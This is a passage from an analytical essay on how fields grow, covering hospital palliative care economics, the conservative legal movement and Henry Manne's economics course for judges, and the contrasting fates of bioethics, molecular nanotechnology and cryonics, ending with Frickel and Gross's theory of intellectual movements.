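Pay alone cannot explain the difference between the specialties, because palliative care is poorly paid too. Morrison and colleagues complain that American insurance rewards procedures and pays poorly for counselling patients and coordinating their care, which is most of what both specialties do. NORC's *Advancing Compassionate and Equitable Care* (2025), an assessment of the Hartford Foundation's more recent grants for serious illness, also lists unsupportive payment models among the obstacles.

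The more important difference is probably that hospitals have a financial reason to cover palliative care's shortfall. Medicare usually pays a hospital a fixed amount per admission, based on the diagnosis, so the hospital can lose money when a dying patient spends weeks in intensive care. Morrison and colleagues report that seeing a palliative care team is associated with savings of more than $3,000 per admission, and about $4,800 for patients with four or more diagnoses. These estimates may be too high if patients who see a team differ from those who don't. But if they are roughly right, a hospital can afford a team whose fees don't cover its salaries. A geriatrician who keeps patients out of hospital mostly saves money for Medicare, and may reduce the local hospital's business.

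Kaiser Permanente, which both insures patients and runs hospitals, keeps the savings from either kind of care. It tested palliative care teams in a randomised trial with 517 hospital patients. After deducting the cost of the teams, it saved $4,855 per patient over six months. The patients were more satisfied with their care, but their symptoms were no better controlled. *Rapid spread of complex change* (Della Penna, Martel and colleagues, 2009) reports that Kaiser's leaders then told all its hospitals to set up teams, and that consultations increased almost tenfold within a year. Staff interviewed at six other health systems for *Building a presence* said that programmes had to make a business case to survive.

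The pattern of adoption does not entirely fit this explanation. For-profit hospitals receive the same fixed payments from Medicare and should be especially keen to save money, but in 2019 only 35 percent of them had a palliative care team, compared with 82 percent of nonprofit hospitals. Size does not explain the gap, because the figures were 63 and 97 percent among hospitals with at least 300 beds. Catholic hospitals were ahead of the rest, at 91 percent (Eisenhauer, *Palliative care map shows that where patients live determines access*). The savings may be smaller or less certain than advocates claim. They probably made palliative care affordable for hospitals that already had other reasons to want it, such as a religious mission or the example of prestigious teaching hospitals.

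Palliative care's continued growth after its funders pulled back also suggests that hospitals' willingness to pay was important. The Project on Death in America closed in 2003 because Soros was reorganising his foundations, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation cut back at about the same time. Lavizzo-Mourey later called the timing a mistake, and her foundation partly made up for it with a further grant. But the share of hospitals with a palliative care team kept rising, from 58 percent in 2008 to 72 percent in 2019, because hospitals were by then paying for the teams themselves. In geriatrics, the Hartford Foundation could pay for doctors' training but could not raise their pay for the rest of their careers.

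## Law and economics and the conservative legal movement

In the early 1970s liberals were much stronger than conservatives in American law schools and in the groups that brought test cases. The Ford Foundation had been funding legal aid organisations and law school fellowships since the 1950s, and "public interest law" almost always meant liberal law. Conservatives spent the next few decades building their own institutions. They succeeded early with law and economics, an academic field that uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, but their first public interest law firms mostly failed.

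The standard history is *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) by the political scientist Steven Teles. Tushnet (2008) writes in *What Consequences Do Ideas Have?* that the book relies on interviews and conservative organisations' internal documents. Muehlhauser thought Teles's book might be the most impressive of the more than 50 histories he read or skimmed.

### How law and economics became respectable

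Law and economics began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. The economist Friedrich Hayek arranged for a foundation, the Volker Fund, to pay for bringing Aaron Director, one of the field's founders, to the university. The field considers a company negligent if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. For example, if a railway could spend $5,000 to remove a 1 percent risk of a $1 million accident, the expected harm is $10,000, so the railway should spend the money. By the same reasoning, criminal penalties should be higher when criminals are less likely to be caught.

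Early researchers in law and economics found many easy discoveries. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled articles that went from first idea to acceptance by a major law review in four days. A field this productive would probably have grown without much help, though perhaps only at a few universities.

Henry Manne, a law professor, did more than anyone to spread law and economics. He ran several-week economics courses for law professors, and in 1974 he founded the field's first research centre, at the University of Miami. In *Response*, a reply to critics of his book, Teles (2009) says that these courses were only partly meant to persuade. Many law professors thought law and economics was strange and slightly disreputable, and avoided hiring people who did it. Spending a few weeks with its practitioners helped with "taking away the whiff of sulphur", after which the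 ideas could compete on their merits.

Manne also raised money for economists to take law degrees. Of the 33 people on this programme, known as Olin Fellows, 16 got academic jobs, mostly in law schools. This is a good result for a small programme, but nobody knows how many would have become academics anyway.

Manne's project at George Mason University's law school succeeded only in part. As dean, he made the school a centre for law and economics, and it rose from obscurity to 41st in the national rankings by 2009. He had also hoped to produce a different kind of lawyer, but students chose the school for its ranking, and Teles thinks their education differed only slightly from what they would have got elsewhere.

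The John M. Olin Foundation became the field's largest funder after learning about it from Manne. In the early 1980s it began paying for programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to keep up, and between 1986 and 1989 programmes followed at eight more, including Stanford, Columbia and Berkeley. From 1985 to 1989 Olin and other conservative foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million, a small sum compared with the hundreds of millions that foundations spent on tobacco control and geriatrics. Law and economics was already entering the academic mainstream by then, so the money probably made it spread faster and further.

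### The course for judges

In 1976 Manne started an economics course for federal judges. It initially lasted three weeks, later two, and classes could run from 9 a.m. until after 10 p.m. His centre paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended, including future Supreme Court justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas.

The lecturers included Milton Friedman and liberals such as Paul Samuelson. George Priest, who often taught on the course, did not think this made it balanced, because "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". The funding was also controversial. The Washington Post reported in 1980 that the programme had 105 corporate contributors, which almost always had a case before some federal judge. Manne admitted applicants in the order they applied, partly to avoid the suspicion that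 he was recruiting judges whom donors wanted to influence.

That rule later helped economists measure the course's effects. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) compared judges' decisions before and after they attended with the decisions of colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. They left out judges who never attended, because those judges were already deciding cases differently. Until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, and some judges had to wait for a later session, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck.

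In simplified form, each decision in the model is the sum of the judge's usual tendency, what was typical for that court in that year, the effect of having taken the course, and chance. Courts assign most cases to judges more or less at random, so judges who had taken the course should have heard the same kinds of cases as their colleagues.

The researchers measured economic language with software that learns which words appear in similar contexts. They used it to calculate how close each opinion's wording was to terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs". They also examined votes in appeals courts and about a million criminal sentences. The estimates below come from the article's October 2024 manuscript.

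| Outcome | Estimated change after the course | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals court opinions | Up by about a third of a standard deviation | Close to zero when all years are included |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up by 16 percentage points | Some estimates show judges already moving this way before they attended |
| Prison sentences for convicted defendants | Up by 6 percentage points | The data start in 1992, when economic ideas were already familiar |
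| Conservative votes in economic cases | Up by 30 points within six years, but by only 5 when all years are included | The first figure rests on 800 observations, and the second could easily be chance |
| Rulings on antitrust law | No clear change | Only about 100 cases |

The most important result, on regulators, needs some caution. Judges may have signed up for the course because they were already becoming more hostile to agencies. When Ash and colleagues allowed each judge to have a separate trend over time, the shift before the course disappeared and the effect of the course remained, but they still could not entirely rule out that the timing reflected judges' changing views. The effect disappeared when they stopped giving each judge's year equal weight, which let busy courts count for more.

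The increase in prison sentences was 8 points for non-drug crimes and about 5 for drug offences. Ash and colleagues connect this difference to Friedman and other lecturers who wanted to legalise drugs. The explanation is plausible, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show that the effects differed.

Ash and colleagues' boldest claim is that the course could account for 10 percent of the rise in judicial conservatism between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They multiply the 5-point effect on conservative votes by the 40 percent of judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise. But the 5-point estimate is so uncertain that the result could be anything from a small fall in conservatism to more than a third of the rise. An earlier version of the paper listed conservative rulings in economic cases and laxer antitrust enforcement among its main findings, but the abstract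 of the published article mentions neither.

Despite these problems, this is unusually strong evidence about a field-building tool. Most evaluations of such work ask grantees whether it helped, or point to a national trend that had many causes. Here the researchers could observe how each judge decided cases that affected other people, before and after the training, and compare that with what similar judges did at the same time. The finding also contrasts with the SUPPORT study, in which giving doctors better information about dying patients did not change the patients' treatment. Judges have wide discretion when the law is unclear, and Manne taught them a general way to use it.

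The study cannot show exactly why the course worked. Manne's centre kept sending judges material and inviting them to further events, and Republican appointees who attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. The lectures, the later contact and the new acquaintances may all have contributed. The study also cannot show how long the effects lasted, because the judges used for comparison eventually took the course too.

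### The law firms that failed

In 1971 Lewis Powell, a lawyer whom President Nixon was about to appoint to the Supreme Court, wrote a memo urging the US Chamber of Commerce to defend business in the courts. The Pacific Legal Foundation opened in Sacramento two years later. By 1978 a national umbrella group had set up six more law firms, five of them outside Washington. *Conservative Lawyers and the Contest over the Meaning of "Public Interest Law"* (Southworth, 2005), which draws on interviews with 72 lawyers, quotes one founder who wanted regulators to think, "whichever way I rule, I'm going to be sued."

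These conservative law firms copied the form of liberal public interest groups without understanding why those groups won. The liberal groups specialised, so a centre for car safety, for example, knew the subject as well as any opponent. The conservative firms each covered a region and took on whatever issues their donors cared about. They seldom brought their own cases and mostly filed amicus briefs, which are written arguments in other people's cases.

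The firms' dependence on local business caused further trouble, because companies often benefit from government intervention. When the Mountain States Legal Foundation in Denver challenged government-created monopolies, its most important funder, the brewer Joe Coors, left the board. Business money also made it hard for the firms to claim that they represented people who could not afford a lawyer, which was the legal basis for their charitable status.

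The Scaife Foundation paid Michael Horowitz, a conservative lawyer, to find out what was wrong with conservative public interest law firms. In his 1980 report, he called most of their lawyers "appallingly mediocre" and said the movement would achieve little while it served businesses that could pay for their own lawyers. He wanted donors to stop funding most of the existing firms and instead support specialised groups, mainly in Washington, that could recruit the best law graduates and convince them that a conservative could also be idealistic.

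Many conservative foundations took the advice and by the 1990s had moved their money to organisations such as the Federalist Society, the Center for Individual Rights (founded in 1989) and the Institute for Justice (1991). The last two repeatedly got important cases before the Supreme Court, and Teles judges that none of the earlier firms came close to their record. Southworth lists 20 conservative and libertarian legal groups founded in the 1990s. One of them, the Alliance Defense Fund, began by making grants for other groups' lawsuits.

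In *The Other Memo That Started the Conservative Legal Movement* (Daley, 2024), the journalist David Daley argues that the Horowitz report matters more than Powell's famous memo. Teles broadly agrees, since he thinks the approach Powell recommended failed. But better strategy is only one possible reason the newer firms did well. They also argued before courts to which Presidents Reagan and Bush had appointed many conservatives. And the Pacific Legal Foundation, which Horowitz exempted from many of his criticisms, won a major property rights case in the Supreme Court in 1987, before either of the newer firms existed.

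### The Federalist Society

Conservative law students who felt out of place at mostly liberal law schools founded the Federalist Society in 1981. It runs student chapters, conferences and debates, often with liberal speakers, and takes no official position on political questions. According to Politico, it has 70,000 members.

Students came to Federalist Society meetings mainly for the arguments, but the meetings also introduced them to judges, professors and future employers who shared their views, and gave them practice at defending those views in public. When Republican administrations needed lawyers or judges, they could ask people who had known the candidates for years. Without the Society, conservatives would have had to build these contacts separately for each new project, and some projects would not have been worth the effort.

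The debates also changed what conservatives believed. In the 1970s many of them favoured judicial restraint, the view that judges should usually defer to elected legislatures. Over several decades they came to prefer "original meaning", the view that judges should apply the Constitution as the public understood it when it was adopted. This gave conservative judges a reason to strike down laws as well as to uphold them.

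### Teles's advice to funders

Teles concludes that the conservative foundations succeeded by funding many separate projects, watching which ones did well, and giving those more money. *Steve Teles' The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, by Levine, points out that some of these projects conflicted, since the same movement backed free-market economics, religious conservatism and original-intent jurisprudence. Teles thinks foundation staff can judge whether a person is worth backing but lack the knowledge to plan a whole field's work, a view he summarizes as "people, not projects".

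He is also sceptical of measuring results too closely. The conservative funders knew their grantees well and relied on their own judgement and on what trusted colleagues told them. They accepted goals that were vague and decades away. Their most valuable results were often by-products. Judges came to Manne's course for the economics and students came to the Federalist Society for the debates, and an event designed only for networking might have attracted neither group.

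This advice conflicts with Bridgespan's, which asks funders to help a field agree on an agenda. The marriage campaign had a written strategy, and it won. But its campaigners shared one goal that courts and legislatures could grant, while the conservative legal movement wanted to change how lawyers thought about many subjects. The movement's funders also weren't always as passive as Teles suggests. Muehlhauser notes that the Olin Foundation became very active and eventually coordinated its spending with other large donors, and several foundations deliberately changed their strategy in response to the Horowitz report.

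The case for many bets is also hard to test. Trusting talented people looks wise in hindsight, when historians know who succeeded, but nobody has counted how many similar bets failed. It is unclear whether the approach suits AI safety, where a bad bet might do harm as well as waste money.

Teles warns most firmly against copying the conservatives' organisations. The Federalist Society worked because conservative students were isolated at liberal law schools, and a liberal version would not meet the same need. The first conservative law firms had made the same mistake by copying liberal groups. He adds that liberals will learn the wrong lessons if they believe in the "myth of diabolical competence", the idea that conservatives had a detailed plan and endless money.

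### Whether the ideas won because they suited the rich

Corporations had good reason to pay for a course that taught judges to be sceptical of regulation. When Manne first sought support for his centre's work, he wrote to 11 major companies, stressing antitrust law, and each gave $10,000. If wealthy beneficiaries explain the movement's success, its methods may not help fields without such beneficiaries.

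Muehlhauser raises this objection about neoliberalism, the movement to revive free-market economics. In 1938, 26 thinkers met to discuss an alternative to both socialism and nineteenth-century laissez-faire. Hayek founded the Mont Pèlerin Society in 1947 to continue the work, and persuaded donors to support academics and writers for decades before expecting political results. When high inflation and unemployment discredited the prevailing economic policies in the 1970s, the neoliberals had an alternative ready, and Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan adopted much of it. Muehlhauser thinks this story is roughly right but leaves out a lot of luck. He also suspects that the biggest reason for neoliberalism's success was that its policies benefited large companies and rich people, who promoted them aggressively.

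Teles doubts that money explains the conservatives' success in law. He found that only one of the 100 largest American foundations by assets in 2009, the Bradley Foundation at number 83, actively supported conservative policy and academic work. Levine reads Teles's book as showing that liberal legal work had far more money. But assets are a poor guide to what foundations spent on law. The list also left out the Koch and Scaife foundations for technical reasons, and it came too late to include Olin, which had spent its money and closed in 2005. A reader of Teles's reply argued more convincingly that a few rich patrons can matter a great deal if they keep paying for the same institutions for decades.

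The movement's history suggests that rich supporters made success possible but didn't determine which efforts succeeded. The regional law firms depended on business and did badly, and their replacements did better after donors reduced that dependence. Manne's course had plenty of corporate money and did well, perhaps because he gave donors no say in choosing the judges and hired economists with reputations to protect. Other fields have grown without wealthy beneficiaries. American environmentalism relied mostly on small donors and often cost businesses money, though Muehlhauser thinks much of its success was accidental. A field whose ideas make nobody richer can still use Manne's methods, but it will probably have more trouble paying for them.

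### From 2009 to 2026

The sociologist Fabio Rojas called the conservative legal movement a failure. Teles, replying to Rojas and other critics in 2009, thought this was exaggerated but conceded that conservatives had achieved least where liberal policies were most firmly established. His example was *Kelo v. New London* (2005), in which the Institute for Justice asked the Supreme Court to stop a city from taking people's homes for private development, and lost. The public was outraged and most states changed their laws, but according to Ilya Somin, a law professor who worked on the case, almost all the new laws were useless.

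The movement has since won much more. The Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, ended most affirmative action in university admissions in 2023, and in 2024 stopped requiring judges to defer to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Southworth (2025) agrees with other scholars that these wins came mainly from appointing justices vetted through the networks of the Federalist Society and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, but argues that appointments don't fully explain them. Somin (2009), in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, had drawn a similar lesson from Teles's book, that lasting legal change needs a supply of trained advocates and law firms as well as public demand and willing judges.

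Luck mattered too. Donald Trump appointed three justices in one term, partly because the Senate refused to consider President Obama's last nominee and because Ginsburg died weeks before the 2020 election. Any Republican president would have tried to choose conservatives, but earlier ones had often been disappointed by their choices. David Souter, for example, voted to preserve abortion rights two years after George H. W. Bush appointed him. The Federalist Society's clearest contribution was probably to make such surprises rarer by giving presidents candidates whose legal views were well known.

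Those views do not always suit the politicians who appoint the judges. In May 2025, after a trade court ruled against his tariffs, Trump said the Federalist Society had given him bad advice about judges and attacked Leonard Leo, its co-chairman. The Supreme Court also ruled against the tariffs in February 2026, with two of Trump's appointees in the majority. The wider conservative movement is also divided. *What the Crackup of the Heritage Foundation Says About the Post-Trump Right* (Zerofsky, July 2026) described an ideological and generational conflict inside Heritage.

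## Bioethics, molecular nanotechnology and cryonics: one research field that took hold and two that stalled

Henry Manne spread law and economics partly by giving sceptical law professors a few weeks with its practitioners. Bioethics, molecular nanotechnology and cryonics also grew up beside established professions, but had very different relations with them. Bioethicists, who study the moral questions that medicine raises, took over a subject that American doctors had neglected. Molecular nanotechnology is the idea of using tiny machines to build things molecule by molecule, and its advocates fell out with chemists. Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures, once today's medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Its advocates fell out with cryobiologists, who study how cold affects living tissue. Neither molecular nanotechnology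 nor cryonics has grown much.

Muehlhauser compared bioethics, molecular nanotechnology and cryonics in his 2017 review of early field growth. He chose his cases partly because they resembled research on risks from advanced AI as it stood in 2016. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly but read only quickly about the other two, and he warns that his impressions of them are more likely to be mistaken.

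### How American doctors lost control of medical ethics

For decades, Americans assumed that doctors were the authorities on medical ethics. From the 1960s, new techniques raised questions that medical training did not answer. When surgeons began transplanting hearts, somebody had to decide when a donor was dead. Dialysis could keep people with failed kidneys alive for years, but there were not enough machines for everyone who needed one. Scandals also called doctors' authority into question. In 1972 the public learned that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease.

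The medical profession mostly saw such questions as a distraction. Robert Baker, a historian of medical ethics on whom Muehlhauser relies heavily, blames the American Medical Association (AMA). From 1903 until the 1970s, the AMA left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles privately and made no authoritative statements. It was also preoccupied with opposing Medicare, Medicaid and the racial integration of medicine. Officials and judges therefore turned to theologians, philosophers and lawyers who had begun to study these questions full-time and to call themselves bioethicists.

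Medical schools quickly began to require ethics courses. None of the 94 schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics. Fifteen taught no ethics, and 56 touched on it in related subjects such as psychiatry. By 1984, 84 percent of schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics during the first two years of study.

Hospital ethics committees, which advise on difficult cases, seem to have spread even faster. In a 1983 survey, only 4.3 percent of hospitals with more than 200 beds had one. A presidential commission then encouraged hospitals to set them up and published a model law for creating them, and by 1985 the figure was 60 percent. Such a large jump in two years suggests the surveys may have counted different things. But in 1988 the body that accredits American hospitals began to require a committee or something equivalent, and nearly every hospital now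 has one.

European countries had the same new techniques, but their medical societies never gave up their authority over ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the practice of euthanasia with the Dutch legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. Britain's National Health Service quietly restricted dialysis to younger patients, also without giving bioethicists a say. Baker concludes that bioethics began in America because American doctors had given up their authority over ethics.

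The comparison is good evidence that new technology alone did not create the field. It is weaker evidence that the AMA's neglect created it, because America also differed from Europe in other ways. For example, American courts settled more medical disputes, and American foundations were willing to pay for new institutes. European doctors kept control of the questions but did not always handle them well. The British restrictions on dialysis denied treatment to old people without any public discussion.

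### What the early funders of bioethics bought

The Rockefeller Foundation supplied much of the initial money for the first major bioethics institute, the Hastings Center, which opened in 1969. The center hired researchers, ran workshops, invited visiting scholars and started the *Hastings Center Report*, which soon became the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which within three years had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Its staff built a research library, edited an encyclopedia of bioethics and produced television programmes. In 1972 the foundation also paid for a medical ethics programme at Harvard's School of Public Health, and in 1973 for the first full programme at a medical school, at the University of Wisconsin.

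Both institutes were therefore already at work when officials and judges needed advice. In 1974, after the Tuskegee scandal, Congress set up a commission on research with human subjects. Early members of the Kennedy Institute's staff wrote the commission's best-known document, the Belmont Report. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed the father of Karen Quinlan, a young woman who had permanently lost consciousness, to have her ventilator disconnected. Most of the committees in the 1983 survey dated from about a year after that ruling.

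When medical schools began to require ethics courses, they needed textbooks, but hardly any existed because there had been no market for them. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, both early recruits to the Kennedy Institute, had written *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, and teachers adopted it. A generation of students and committee members learned to discuss cases using the book's four principles: respecting patients' autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and acting justly.

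Muehlhauser estimates that all this cost $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Even allowing for the roughly sixfold rise in prices since then, that is far less than the $451 million the Hartford Foundation put into geriatrics. He thinks the funders of bioethics did most of the obvious things and "got lucky" in how much they achieved. Their timing was certainly lucky, since nobody could have known that the Tuskegee scandal would break a year after the Kennedy Institute opened. But heart transplants and the shortage of dialysis machines had already made it likely that hard questions would keep arising.

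Muehlhauser suspects that the field would have grown much more slowly without this money, though he says it is hard to know. Commissions and courts would have needed advice anyway, and without the institutes they might have taken it from lawyers, or from doctors who came to the subject late. The foundations may therefore have influenced whose views prevailed more than whether anyone studied the subject. The early bioethicists were more cautious than doctors about new medical techniques, and more inclined to reason from religion and duty than from consequences. Many doctors resented them. The laws and court decisions of that period still have an outsized effect on American medicine.

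People still argue about whether the change was an improvement, and Muehlhauser takes no side. The spread of courses and committees indicates how much authority the field has, but not whether doctors treat patients better as a result.

### Drexler, Smalley and the molecular assembler

The Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 to describe very precise machining, according to MIT Technology Review. K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at MIT, brought it to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book was about molecular assemblers, proposed machines that would place molecules precisely enough to build almost anything physically possible. Drexler expected assemblers to manufacture goods without pollution, greatly extend human life and let people colonise the solar system. He also warned that self-copying assemblers could threaten life on Earth.

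Politicians soon took an interest in molecular nanotechnology. Reason's *It's a Small, Small World* describes a 1992 congressional hearing at which Al Gore, days before he became Bill Clinton's running mate, discussed the idea with Drexler and seemed to know the subject well.

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, became interested in nanotechnology after reading *Engines of Creation*, but later became Drexler's most prominent critic. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that two problems made assemblers impossible. An assembler's "fingers" would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat for enough to fit around a chemical reaction. They would also be too sticky to let go of the atoms they were carrying.

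Drexler answered with an open letter in April 2003, according to the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit he had cofounded to prepare society for advanced technologies. *Chemical & Engineering News* published the full exchange between the two men on December 1 of that year, and Baum (2003) introduced it in *Nanotechnology*.

Drexler complained that he had never proposed what Smalley was attacking. He said his machines would move reactive molecules and would not need a finger for every atom, because the atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours. He compared them to enzymes and ribosomes, which carry out precise chemistry in living cells without any fingers. Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes could do precise chemistry, but objected that they work only in water and cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. If Drexler had in mind some kind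 of enzyme that worked without water, Smalley wanted to know what it was.

Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring two molecules together in a chosen position, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules drift in a liquid until they collide. This would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. He added that parts a million times smaller could repeat their movements a million times more often, so a factory built from them would produce far more for its weight.

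Smalley was not persuaded. If a robot arm pushes two molecules together, he wrote, they will react, but usually not in the way the designer wants. The atoms must follow a particular path as old bonds break and new ones form. Guiding them along that path takes a larger structure that surrounds the molecules and acts on them, much as an enzyme does. He thought Drexler's method could control only a "very, very short" list of reactions.

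Drexler and Smalley's underlying disagreement was about how many useful reactions a machine can control just by positioning the molecules, and neither had an experiment that could settle it. Drexler cited the calculations in *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book, while Smalley relied on general chemical principles. Smalley also treated Drexler's failure to describe a working method as tacit agreement that the idea was impossible, which does not follow. Still, someone who proposes a new technology normally has to show that it can work, and Drexler had not done so.

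Smalley's motives were only partly scientific. He had spent a decade promoting a national programme of nanoscale research, and he feared that speculation about its dangers would reduce public support for it. In his last letter, he accused Drexler of inventing a monster that had "scared our children", according to a 2004 article in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society.

### How Congress dropped the study of molecular manufacturing

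President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and Congress appropriated about $20.9 billion for nanotechnology research between the fiscal years 2001 and 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015). Muehlhauser writes that Drexler was largely left out of the initiative, but mistakenly says that President George W. Bush created it in 2003. In December of that year, Bush signed a law that set rules for the existing programme and authorised several more years of spending.

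That law nearly required an official review of Drexler's ideas. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), as it stood in May, included a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible. If it was, the reviewers were also to estimate when it might become possible on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda. But the final law, U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), required a study only of "molecular self-assembly", a process scientists already knew was possible, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them.

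The New Atlantis, which was sympathetic to Drexler, traced the change to the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for nanotechnology companies. One of the group's officials had told a reporter that it approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. The group's president mocked people who believed there had been a plot to remove it.

The U.S. Congress passed the law on November 20, 2003, eleven days before the exchange between Drexler and Smalley appeared in print, so the published debate cannot have caused the change, though Smalley's earlier criticism may have contributed. Companies, as well as scientists, wanted to keep their distance from Drexler. They were already using simple nanotechnology in products such as sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers, and would have had little to gain from a public discussion of self-copying machines.

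The change of wording mattered less than Drexler's supporters feared, because the review committee chose to consider more ambitious kinds of manufacturing anyway. Its report, the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), disappointed both sides. The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key concepts in an experiment. It thought that the speed, error rates and efficiency of the factories Drexler proposed could not "be reliably predicted". Computer models could show that a structure would be stable, but not how to build it. Smalley had called the idea impossible, but the committee did not, and it recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments connected to the long-term goal.

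By then Drexler had lost his standing in the field he had made famous. Regis (2004), in *The incredible shrinking man*, described him as an industry outcast. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is chemistry and materials science. Molecular technology has advanced a good deal since the 1980s, but mostly not toward the factories Drexler proposed, which remain theoretical.

### Cryonics and the cryobiologists

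Companies and nonprofits such as Alcor have offered cryonics since the 1960s, but according to Muehlhauser they had preserved only about 250 people by 2017. Nobody has revived any of them. Cryonics has never become part of normal medical practice, most scientists are very sceptical of it, and it has attracted little research money.

Cryobiologists actively opposed cryonics. According to a history that Muehlhauser cites, they repeatedly called cryonicists frauds, and stopped only when the cryonicists threatened to sue. Their professional societies passed over members with links to cryonics for promotion or asked them to resign, and changed their bylaws to keep out new members with such links. Cryobiologists also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. Cryobiologists wrote to the California board that regulated funeral directors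 and embalmers, urging it to investigate cryonicists and shut them down.

A cryonicist wrote this history, and Muehlhauser notes that it may be biased. Cryobiologists also had reason to be concerned, since people were paying for a procedure that nobody could show would work. But some of these measures went well beyond warning the public and made it harder for anyone with the right training to investigate whether cryonics could work.

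### Whether hostility or infeasibility held the two fields back

Muehlhauser suggests that the advocates of both fields brought some of this hostility on themselves. They wrote for the public before they had done much technical work, and journalists gave them a lot of attention. Chemists and cryobiologists resented this, partly because they wrongly suspected that the publicity had brought in a lot of funding. The advocates were also dismissive of the established scientists, who were best placed to join them or help them get grants. The scientists responded by shutting them out. Muehlhauser stresses that he is very unsure how much difference any of this made.

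The history of nanotechnology only partly fits this account. Drexler published his first technical paper on the subject in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, five years before *Engines of Creation*. But that paper was theoretical, and Drexler's detailed analysis came six years after the popular book. The publicity also helped the field by leading Smalley, who became one of the most effective champions of federal nanotechnology research, to take up the subject.

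The simpler explanation, which Muehlhauser also raises, is that the fields stalled because their central claims were not feasible. Scientists might then have been hostile to the advocates and shut them out mainly because the claims were implausible. If so, better manners would not have helped much. The two fields are also not entirely separate examples, since Drexler suggested in *Engines of Creation* that molecular machines might one day repair and revive frozen patients.

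DNA nanotechnology, which builds tiny structures from strands of DNA, is a useful comparison. Its founder, Ned Seeman, worked largely alone for about 20 years, improving his techniques and making impressive structures with no practical use. By the early 2000s the tools were good enough to make more exciting things, and other research groups joined. Snodin and Kinniment, in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, judge that by 2001 the field could have survived without him, partly because of the new federal programme.

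Seeman's success is consistent with Muehlhauser's advice to do the technical work first. But Seeman could follow that advice because DNA allowed him to start with small experiments that worked. Drexler's design offered fewer such early steps, and cryonicists cannot demonstrate success until someone revives a patient. The lack of results probably held both fields back more than hostility did. The hostility may still have mattered, because it discouraged the scientists most capable of producing results.

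### Frickel and Gross's theory of intellectual movements

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) try to explain why some new research ideas take hold by comparing the groups that promote them to social movements. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as an organised effort to change a discipline through ideas or methods that many of its members would contest. They consider such movements political by nature, because success means taking attention, posts and money from others.

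Frickel and Gross expect a movement to be more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main ideas of the day. It is then more likely to succeed if it has resources, regular contact with potential recruits, and members who present its ideas in a way that appeals to the discipline. The table applies these conditions to the three fields.

| Condition | Bioethics | Molecular nanotechnology | Cryonics |
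|---|---|---|---|
| Unhappy scholars of high status | Theologians and philosophers, mostly from outside medicine | Drexler, who was not an established chemist; a Nobel laureate opposed him | Few; cryobiologists with links to cryonics risked their positions |
| Resources | Foundation grants, two institutes and a journal | Private donors, but little of the federal money | Private donors and very little research money |
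| Contact with recruits | Graduate students, and later nearly all medical students | A popular book and the Foresight Institute, but poor relations with chemists | Professional societies kept cryonicists out |
| Appeal to the discipline | Principles that doctors could apply to cases | Promises aimed at the public, and criticism of mainstream science | Promises aimed at the public, and criticism of mainstream science |

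The theory matches the outcomes fairly well, but this is weak support for it, because anyone who already knows which field succeeded can easily find the conditions the theory calls for. Bioethics is also an awkward example of a movement in this sense, because it met little organised resistance from American medicine. Doctors resented the bioethicists, but their profession had largely abandoned the subject.

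Frickel and Gross offered these conditions as a starting point and had not tested them systematically. In a 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Frickel said later researchers had mostly added to the theory instead of challenging it. One study, for instance, examined how emotions help such movements grow. He wanted more comparisons between disciplines and countries, because it is hard to generalize from individual case studies.

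In the same interview, Frickel called it a mistake to believe that the best new ideas drive science forward. In his view, a good idea is necessary but not enough, and ideas win when their supporters build alliances and outmanoeuvre their opponents. This is a useful warning to researchers who expect good work to succeed on its merits. But the theory is little help when people disagree about whether an idea is good, which is the main question about molecular nanotechnology and cryonics. Bioethicists had to give judges and hospitals answers they could defend, whereas Drexler and the cryonicists needed a technology that worked.

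### What ten technology fields had in common

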